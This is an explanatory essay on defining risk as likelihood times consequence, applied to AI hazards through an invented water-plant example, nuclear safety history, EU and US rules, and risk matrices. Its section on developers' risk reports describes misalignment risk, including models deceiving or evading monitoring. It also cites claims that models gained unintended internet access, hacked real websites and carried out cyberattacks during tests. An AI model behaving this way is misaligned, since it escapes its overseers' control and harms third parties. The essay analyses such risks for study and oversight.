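# Risk as likelihood times consequence, and its limits for AI hazards

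## What does it mean to define risk as likelihood times consequence?

Risk assessment is the practice of working out what harm an activity could do, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Engineers assess the risks of reactors and dams, insurers those of houses and ships, regulators those of drugs and chemicals. A common way to express the result is to multiply two numbers:

R = P × C

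The likelihood, P, is the probability of a harm in a stated period or per use, or its frequency. The consequence or severity, C, is the size of the harm if it happens, in deaths, money or some other stated unit. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

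People now apply the same thinking to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks that their developers never specified. Most errors these models make, like a clumsy summary or a wrong date, do little harm. The same kind of error can do great harm when a model advises the operators of a power grid or a waterworks, and what the formula leaves out matters a good deal in those settings.

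R is an average. When an activity can go wrong in several ways, the analyst multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected loss:

expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an online textbook chapter, expresses this sum in euros per year, because the probabilities are per year and the losses are in euros. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants, gives an example that uses deaths instead of money. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one accident in 300 killed someone. Multiplying 15 million accidents a year by 1/300 of a death per accident gives 50,000 deaths a year. Dividing that by a population of 200 million gives each person a 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, chance of dying in a car accident each year.

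The toll from car accidents in any single year is close to the expected toll, because there are millions of accidents, most of them unrelated to one another, and random variation mostly averages out. A highway department can therefore use the expected toll to plan.

### Two errors with the same expected loss

Now take an invented case. A water-treatment plant uses a language model that gives its operators 10,000 recommendations a year. Error A happens once in 100 recommendations and costs 1,000 dollars, say in wasted chemicals. Error B happens once in 10 million recommendations and costs 100 million dollars, because unsafe water reaches a city. The formula treats them alike:

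- Error A: 10,000 × 1/100 × 1,000 dollars = 100,000 dollars a year
- Error B: 10,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 100,000,000 dollars = 100,000 dollars a year

If errors occur independently, we can distinguish the two with a few more lines of arithmetic. The standard deviation in the table is the usual measure of how far a yearly total differs from its average.

| | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per year | 100 | 0.001 |
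| Expected loss per year | 100,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| Standard deviation of the yearly loss | about 10,000 dollars | about 3.2 million dollars |
| Chance of at least one in 30 years | practically certain | about 3% |

Error A is a running cost that the plant can budget for to within 20 percent in nearly every year. Error B costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, on average, and 100 million dollars in the other one, so its cost in a given year is never close to its average of 100,000 dollars.

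The likelihood of error A is also easier to estimate than that of error B. Error A happens about eight times a month, so a few months of logs are enough to estimate its rate fairly well. Error B is expected only about once in 1,000 years. If its true rate were ten times what the operators believe, its expected loss would be a million dollars a year, but they would have almost no way of noticing. The plant would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without error B, compared with 99% if their estimate were right.

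The ranking also depends on whose losses are counted. If the plant's owner can pay out at most 20 million dollars before going bankrupt, the owner's expected loss from error B is 20,000 dollars a year, a fifth of the expected loss from error A. The city bears the rest of the loss from error B. An owner who correctly applied the formula to the company's own accounts would fix error A first.

### Kaplan and Garrick's objection

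Cases like this are why Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition and prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. For a single scenario, the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which they consider clearly different things. For many scenarios, the product becomes the expected loss, which is only the mean of a range of possible losses, and they think one number can't convey that range.

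Their replacement is a list. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence c, and the risk is the full set:

R = {(s₁, p₁, c₁), (s₂, p₂, c₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, cₙ)}

To plot the list, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting risk curve gives the chance of a loss of a certain size *or more*. For the water plant, the curve has two steps. Single losses of 1,000 dollars or more happen about 100 times a year. Losses of more than 1,000 dollars happen once in 1,000 years, and the largest is 100 million dollars. A second plant that makes error A twice as often and never makes error B has the same expected loss of 200,000 dollars a year, but its curve drops to zero just past 1,000 dollars.

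Kaplan and Garrick consider even one curve insufficient, because the analyst may be unsure where it runs. They distinguish frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials and can be counted at least in principle, from probability, which they use to measure a state of knowledge. "Once in 100" for error A is an observed frequency at the plant. "Once in 10 million" for error B can only be somebody's belief about a frequency, and that belief covers a range of values. They therefore draw a family of curves, so that a reader can see, for instance, the frequency that the analyst is 90% sure the true one does not exceed. They reject the complaint that probability is useless when data are scarce, because they think that is exactly when it is needed.

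This is a strong case against using the product to describe risk, but a weaker one against using it to make decisions. Someone choosing between two plants must rank them somehow, and if their risk curves cross, the curves alone don't settle the ranking. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the curves can be reduced to a single number, for example by weighting each loss by how much it matters before averaging, but they warn that this discards a great deal of information. They would rather show the decision-maker both sets of curves and ask whether the safer design is worth the extra money. For the same reason, they deny that any level of risk can be judged acceptable without considering its costs, its benefits and the alternatives. That view is in tension with the use of a risk threshold, a fixed limit on the likelihood of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept.

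### Definitions in law and in standards

Legal definitions mostly leave open whether risk is a product or a list. Article 3(2) of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm. This wording comes almost word for word from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) notes that many international product standards are based on this guide. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly describes risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

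None of these texts requires multiplication. The EU AI Act uses the word "combination", so it is not authority for R = P × C. Probability and severity can be combined as a product, as Kaplan and Garrick's full list, or in a risk matrix, a table that sorts hazards into cells by bands of likelihood and consequence (and has ranking problems of its own). Two companies could therefore both follow the definition, with one ranking errors A and B as equal and the other ranking B far higher.

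ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses. Touzet and colleagues set it aside for advanced AI because it deals with risk to an organisation, while they are concerned with harm to society at large. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the outline of its process from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, for much the same reason. If the water plant's objective is a balanced budget, an assessment under ISO 31000 leads to the bankrupt owner's calculation above, whereas one under Guide 51 starts with harm to the people who drink the water.

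### How the Reactor Safety Study calculated a rare accident

All of these definitions need a likelihood, and nobody can look one up for an accident that has never happened. The nuclear industry faced this problem early. A 1957 US government study estimated the damage from a major reactor accident but had no method for calculating its probability. Some of the experts consulted for it refused to give a figure, according to *WASH-1400*, a history of the episode written for the NRC (Bartel, 2016). A contractor tried again in the mid-1960s and estimated the chance of catastrophe at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident, and the government put the estimates aside.

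The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first successful full-scale use of what is now called probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them. The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves, operator mistakes and maintenance errors that could cause it. Engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, so they could estimate the likelihood of a system failure that nobody had seen.

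In an invented example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in 10. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 100, and the core loses its cooling once in 100,000 years. But if one botched maintenance job disables both pumps, they fail together one time in 10, and the accident is ten times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Bartel attributes the large error in the contractor's absurd figures to the difficulty of estimating such failures.

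The NRC study took three years, cost about four million dollars and analysed two plants in detail. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Using 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather and population data, it calculated that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths about once in a million years. Its figure for a meteorite striking a US population centre and killing as many people was the same. The study defined risk as frequency times magnitude but published its main results as curves, which Kaplan and Garrick later cited as the best-known examples of their kind.

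A later review cast doubt on the comparison with meteorites. After complaints from Congress, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group's report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), found the method sound but the study's margins of error "greatly understated". Data were thin, the statistics were sometimes wrong, and the study could not properly quantify common-cause failures. Other flaws made the estimated risk too high. For example, the calculations gave no credit for operators improvising to prevent an accident from getting worse, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also judged that the executive summary, the part most people read, described the study poorly and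 was open to misuse.

In January 1979 the Commission accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable (NRC, 1979). It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. The two positions are compatible because its instructions to staff distinguished between absolute and relative numbers. Staff could use the estimates to compare designs or to see which accident sequences mattered most, keeping the criticisms in mind, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on them. A ranking stays the same if every estimate is ten times too low, but it can change if only some of them are. The water plant has this second problem, because its figure for error A is reliable and its figure for error B is not.

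Ten weeks later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small coolant leak. The study had not described the actual sequence, in which operators shut off pumps they needed, but it had identified small leaks as a more serious danger than engineers had supposed. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. The NRC recalled in a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995) that both major investigations of the accident recommended more use of probabilistic methods. The calculation was useful for directing attention to neglected dangers, although its overall risk estimate remained in doubt.

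One member of the Lewis group, Frank von Hippel, disagreed on a narrower point. He doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. At the time of the study, reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, while the study calculated one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, a period a hundred times longer. The same doubt applies to an estimate of "once in 10 million" for error B.

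### What the product assumes

Defining risk as just likelihood times consequence makes sense only if the analyst knows the scenarios, can estimate stable likelihoods, can measure every harm in one unit, and does not mind how the losses are spread.

The first difficulty is listing the scenarios. Lewis and colleagues thought it impossible in principle to draw a complete set of trees, so an analyst can at most argue that the missing branches add little to the risk. Kaplan and Garrick answer that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too, and they propose adding an "other" category whose probability falls as years pass without a surprise. This helps estimate P but not C, because nobody can say how bad an accident would be if nobody has thought of it, and without C the product can't be calculated. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider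 the problem worse for AI, because classical methods presuppose that engineers can name most failure modes in advance, while a language model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

A likelihood usually comes from a base rate (how often the event has happened in a defined set of comparable cases), a calculation like the nuclear one, or expert elicitation (a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people). Sometimes none of these methods works. The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out of its totals because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability. It also warned against scaling its figures up to the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, since later reactors would differ from the ones it had studied. The water plant's model may change much sooner than that. If the supplier replaces it in the spring, last year's count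 of error A will be for a product the plant no longer uses.

Calculating a single R requires measuring all harm in one unit, which is easy to overlook when everything is already in dollars. The study kept deaths, injuries and property damage separate, and Kaplan and Garrick allow for harm with several dimensions, which turns the curve into a surface. To get one R for error B, someone has to put a price on a case of poisoning, and the ranking of A and B then depends on that price.

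Indifference to spread is the assumption that people notice last, because the average loss can stay the same when the assumption fails. If 1,000 water plants like this one agree to share their losses, and their errors are independent, the pool pays for about one error B a year, at a cost to each plant of 100,000 dollars, and the formula works as well as it does for cars. If all 1,000 plants run the same model, and the same flaw sets off error B everywhere on the same day, the expected loss is the same, but the pool pays nothing for 1,000 years on average and then owes 100 billion dollars at once.

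## Who applies the formula to AI, and do they calculate it?

Regulators, AI developers and courts all consider likelihood and consequence, but hardly anyone multiplies them for a general-purpose model. They often put a number on the consequence, such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars, but usually describe the likelihood with an adjective. The decision to release a model tends to depend on how capable it is.

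### Estimates and tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has the most explicit rule. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code covers severe risks in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

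Measure 3.4 requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk it has identified, but lets the company choose the form of the estimate. It may give a single word such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" by "high", a matrix entry with ranges of percentages and euros, or a probability distribution. Only the last two formats provide numbers to multiply. Because the measure requires "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, a regulator could object to a bare "moderate" where better evidence exists. But a company could still call both errors at the water plant "moderate", and a reader would not learn that one happens eight times a month and the other once in 1,000 years.

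Under Measure 4.1, the company sets tiers for each risk and uses them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The company may add estimates of risk to the definition, but it doesn't have to. The Code requires capability tiers for four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, a company may use a different criterion, such as a risk threshold, if tiers are unsuitable.

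A company therefore has to estimate the risk but may then decide on the basis of a capability test. The Code connects the estimate to the decision only loosely. The company must take its risk analysis into account, justify its belief that the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities or people get around its safeguards. But Measure 4.1 doesn't specify what a company should do with an estimate of, say, a 1% chance of a billion-euro loss. Two companies with that estimate could reach opposite decisions and both document a justification.

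Capability is only one of the things that determine likelihood. Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at finding flaws in a waterworks' software. One company offers its model only to vetted customers and monitors what they do with it, while the other lets anyone download its model. Both models are in the same tier, but an attack is much more likely with the second. The Code addresses this difference by requiring each company to describe in advance the safeguards a model needs at each tier. That works if somebody has matched the safeguards to the risk, which requires the estimate that Measure 3.4 allows them to give in one word. The main argument for using capability anyway is that a developer can test it before release.

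The Code has stricter requirements for forecasts of capability. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may give this estimate as a probability distribution. So a company could publish a careful forecast of when a dangerous ability will arrive but describe the harm that might follow with a single adjective.

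### Developers' scores

NVIDIA, a chip maker that also releases AI models, does calculate risk by multiplying. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes two separate scores. The preliminary score is the highest of three ratings, each from 1 to 5, for a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" gets a 5 even if its owner uses it only to recommend films. If a model scores 5, an independent committee must approve a detailed assessment, while a score of 4 requires approval from a business unit leader. The preliminary score doesn't include likelihood, and ordinary safeguards can't lower it, although restricting the model to a well-tested use can.

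The detailed assessment then gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". Each of the other four items gets 0.5, 1 or 2 points, with more points for harm that is lasting, sudden, hidden or random. The third factor resembles one in failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method that multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection.

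At the water plant, error A is frequent, but its effects are brief and gradual, operators notice it easily and it occurs at a uniform rate, so it scores 4 × 1 × 1.5 = 6. Error B is very rare, but it is sudden, hidden and random and can do permanent damage, so it scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. Most people would also rank B above A. But the scores don't reflect how many people are hurt, because NVIDIA bases severity only on duration and speed. An error that poisons ten people scores the same as one that poisons 10,000 if the two are equally lasting and sudden. The frequency ratings also reduce the 100,000-fold difference between the two error rates to a factor of four, a fault common in risk matrices.

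NVIDIA's example is a disinformation hazard that scores 49 points, then 5 after the company blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of use and adds watermarks. A score of 49 is impossible under the published scales, where the possible values jump from 48 to 64. The entry is only a template, so the error is harmless, but nobody seems to have calculated the score. Simkin and colleagues consider the relative level of risk across models and hazards far more useful than the absolute numbers, which is close to what the NRC told its staff about reactor estimates in 1979. They also wrote that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, so it had not yet applied the scheme to the hardest cases.

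Elon Musk's company xAI included frequencies in its risk management framework of August 2025. To be deployed, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, for example about biological weapons, and be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. An outsider can check these limits, which is an advantage over adjectives such as "high". But they only measure how a model behaves in a test. Estimating the likelihood of harm also requires knowing, among other things, how many people ask, how persistent they are and how many could act on the answer. For example, if a model answers 1 restricted query in 20 and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times in different words has a 64% chance of getting an answer.

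### How reviewers rate the frameworks

These schemes are unusual in using numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score in this December 2025 assessment was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

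The criteria include a stated risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, and the strictest version requires it to be expressed as a product of severity and probability. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. In their frameworks, companies tended to promise to avoid "severe" harm or keep risk "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so if all of them became less careful together, none would breach its own standard.

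The method behind the criteria would close the gap in the EU Code. A company first states its tolerance, such as a hypothetical limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. It then models how a given ability could lead to such an accident, and uses that model to work out which test result should trigger action and how strong its safeguards must then be. If it can't make them that strong, it stops. The capability tier remains, but the company can now explain why it is set at that level. The modelling step is the weakest part, because it needs likelihoods that companies say they cannot estimate.

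The scores partly support that excuse. Stelling and colleagues worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance and was the lowest of the four areas. Companies can copy committees and audits from banks, but no AI company has yet shown the others how to calculate a tolerance for catastrophe.

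The ratings measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and they rest on the assumption that nuclear power and aviation are the right models. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, which had scored best, replaced its framework with a new version in early 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle, which makes Anthropic less likely to set a fixed numerical tolerance.

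### What Anthropic means by "low"

Even so, Anthropic comes closer than most to writing out the formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and deals at greatest length with misalignment, which roughly means behaviour by a model that a fully informed and reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. The worry is that a model with broad access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic treats the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm left over after safeguards. It divides most of this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Each part is then a product:

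risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

This is an expected loss with an extra factor for safeguards, but Anthropic describes the factors in words, not numbers. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low". It considers severe misalignment that is both unknown and widespread "very unlikely", and says that if it existed, its harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can't multiply these words and may understand them very differently. If one reader takes "likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards prevent 70% of the harm and another takes it to mean 99%, the first will expect thirty times as much remaining harm as the second.

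In his *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the equation an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only if somebody can measure the terms. He is right that it yields no number, but it helps a critic find the assumption that matters most, which is Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to deceive or evade the company's monitoring). If that claim is false, two factors in the product get worse at once, like the two reactor pumps disabled by one botched maintenance job. Unknown misalignment becomes more probable, because finding no sign of it in the logs is only weak evidence that it is absent. Safeguards also prevent less of the harm, because they rely on the same monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail along with this one.

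Mowshowitz has a reason to doubt the monitoring. He says that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three cases, and that the company noticed only during a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Anthropic has changed the wording of its overall risk ratings over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated it "very low" in February, and the company changed this to "very low, but higher than for previous models" by April and "low" in August. Outsiders cannot tell whether the risk doubled over those ten months or grew a hundredfold. The April wording is particularly awkward because Anthropic believed the risk had risen, but not by enough to reach the next rating on its scale.

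SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the August change to recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic's detailed claims about naturally arising misalignment still led it to a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. That is a sensible precaution, but one word now expresses both the size of the risk and the company's confidence in its estimate. Kaplan and Garrick drew a family of curves to show the two separately.

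### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has checked several of these ratings and usually found that the conclusion is probably right but the argument for it is weaker than it should be. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). That record is good evidence against frequent harm, but a rare harm could easily not have occurred yet.

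Two months later METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on models that might automate research and development. In that part, Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and a summary that counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

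In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded similarly to the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. A rating based on limited ability may not hold for the next model. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This last criticism is the most serious, because a rating of "low" is very weak evidence if the company would have reached it whether the risk was low or high.

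Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, anyone who worked only from the published report would overestimate the share of harm that safeguards prevent. Their review had limits too, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

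In November, METR published a second review of the August report, with much wider access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded, with reduced confidence, that its AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the level at which it would start to worry. So the gap in the EU Code can occur in practice. On METR's reading, the models were acceptable based on estimated risk, but the company may already have been due to act under the capability threshold.

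Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't properly audit such claims because companies don't state them in a standard form that evidence could confirm or refute. A likelihood rating of "low" has this problem, since neither a single catastrophe nor a year without one would prove the rating right or wrong. A numerical estimate for one rare event has the same weakness, but a reviewer can at least check many such estimates against what happens, or ask how a company arrived at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100.

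For infrastructure, the scope of these ratings matters more than their wording. Anthropic's April document and the August report both exclude "honest mistakes" from the misalignment risk they assess. A model that recommends the wrong dose of chlorine because it misread a table therefore does not count as misaligned. Error B could be common at every waterworks that uses the model even if the misalignment rating is "low".

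### Courts and statutes

Negligence law does cover honest mistakes, and it has had a version of the formula since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, while a tug's crew was adjusting mooring lines in New York harbour, a barge broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, times the resulting loss, L. An owner is negligent who omits a precaution when

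B < P × L

Hand did not put any numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and that it was fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that one could in theory estimate the probability from statistics, but that they were never available.

Suppose the water plant could prevent every error B with an independent sensor and shut-off valve that cost 60,000 dollars a year. The expected loss is 100,000 dollars a year, so an owner who doesn't install them is negligent. If error B happens once in 20 million recommendations instead of once in 10 million, the expected loss is 50,000 dollars a year and the owner has acted reasonably. The verdict therefore depends on whether the accident happens every 1,000 years or every 2,000, which no court could establish from the plant's logs. Because L includes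 the city's losses, the owner could not justify leaving out the valve on the grounds that the company can pay only a limited amount.

Statutes on advanced AI quantify the loss but not its probability. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident, but it sets no minimum probability. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. The act therefore links severity to capability much as the EU does, without requiring developers to calculate a likelihood.

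Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to a million dollars when a company violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a risk had stopped being "acceptable", and much easier to prove that a company had exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000. The act therefore gives companies a reason not to state the numerical tolerances that Stelling and colleagues want.

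The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. "Unreasonable" is a term from negligence law, and a court could have interpreted it with Hand's test, weighing the likelihood of harm against the cost of precautions. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the prohibition and brought the act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's law. Neither state now requires a developer to show that the likelihood of a catastrophe is below a stated figure.

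Error B would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in either state, however likely it was. Its cost of 100 million dollars is a tenth of the financial threshold. Even if it seriously injured more than 50 people, the definition covers only harm from a model that does one of three things: gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. A wrong recommendation that a plant operator reads and follows is none of these, so the people who drank the water would mostly have to rely on ordinary liability law, including Hand's test, for which P is unknown.

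## Why do risk matrices put hazards in the wrong order?

A risk matrix replaces the formula's two numbers, likelihood and consequence, with bands. An analyst who doesn't know whether an accident has a 3% or a 6% chance of happening in a year may still be confident that it is "unlikely". The analyst finds the row with that label, picks a column for the consequence, and reads the colour of the cell where they meet. Red typically means the organisation must act, yellow that it should reduce the risk if it can, and green that it can accept the risk. This takes minutes and requires no data. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reports that the World Health Organization and the Canadian province of Alberta use the method for drinking water, so the water plant may already have a matrix.

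Matrices go wrong when people use them to rank hazards. Here is an invented one in which every band covers a factor of ten:

| Rank | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01–0.1% a year | 10,000–100,000 dollars |
| 2 | 0.1–1% a year | 100,000–1 million dollars |
| 3 | 1–10% a year | 1–10 million dollars |
| 4 | 10–100% a year | 10–100 million dollars |
| 5 | 1–10 times a year | 100 million–1 billion dollars |

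The ranks are ordinal, giving only an order, so a likelihood of rank 4 is not twice a likelihood of rank 2. Many organisations multiply the ranks anyway to get a score between 1 and 25. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* traces two examples of this to standards committees. Nobody would multiply "high" by "moderate", as Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, but the operation looks reasonable once the words have numbers.

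### Three errors on one matrix

A risk matrix can give the same score to hazards with very different expected losses, a problem critics call range compression. For example, the cell in row 3, column 4 covers likelihoods of 1–10% a year and losses of 10–100 million dollars. A hazard at the bottom of both ranges has an expected loss of 100,000 dollars a year (1% of 10 million), while one at the top of both has an expected loss of 10 million dollars a year (10% of 100 million). Both score 12, although the second expected loss is a hundred times the first.

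A matrix can also reverse the order of two hazards:

- Hazard X has an 11% chance a year of costing 1.1 million dollars. It scores 4 × 3 = 12, and its expected loss is 121,000 dollars a year.
- Hazard Y has a 9% chance a year of costing 9.9 million dollars. It scores 3 × 3 = 9, and its expected loss is 891,000 dollars a year.

Y is about seven times worse than X but gets the lower score, because X only just reaches row 4 while Y is near the top of both its bands. Scores can also depend on how the analyst rounds. Error B at the water plant happens once in 1,000 years and costs 100 million dollars, which puts it exactly where four cells meet, so it could score 4, 5, 8 or 10.

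The third error comes from multiplying the ranks, and it would remain if every hazard were in the middle of its cell. The five cells on the diagonal from a rare catastrophe to a frequent nuisance all cover the same range of expected losses, but their products differ:

| Likelihood rank | Consequence rank | Expected loss per year | Ranks multiplied | Ranks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000–1 million dollars | 5 | 6 |
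| 2 | 4 | 10,000–1 million dollars | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 10,000–1 million dollars | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 10,000–1 million dollars | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000–1 million dollars | 5 | 6 |

Multiplying the row and column numbers gives hazards at the ends of the diagonal lower scores than those in the middle, so a rare catastrophe scores 5 and a middling hazard with the same expected loss scores 9. The catastrophe even ranks below a hazard in row 2, column 3, which scores 6 although its expected loss is typically a tenth as large.

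Adding the ranks removes this error. When each band is ten times the one below it, a rank counts powers of ten. Multiplying two numbers adds their powers of ten, so 100 × 1,000 has 2 + 3 = 5 zeros. On this matrix, ranks that add up to s mean an expected loss between 10ˢ⁻² and 10ˢ dollars a year. The International Maritime Organization's guidelines on ship safety add ranks for this reason.

Adding the scores doesn't remove the other two errors. If two sums differ by 2 or more, the hazards are in the right order. If they differ by 1, as they do for X and Y (7 and 6), the hazard with the lower sum can be up to ten times worse. If hazards are equally likely to lie anywhere within their cells on a logarithmic scale, about 1 such pair in 24 is in the wrong order. Hazards with equal sums can't be ranked.

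### "Worse than useless"

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that errors like these come from the mathematics of matrices, not just from careless design. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In the other pairs, the two hazards either share a rating or have ratings that don't guarantee which is worse.

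One of his examples, which Krisper retells, compares two fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the larger spill gets the higher rating. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. The top band has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one. Error A at the water plant, which happens 100 times a year, would be underrated for the same reason.

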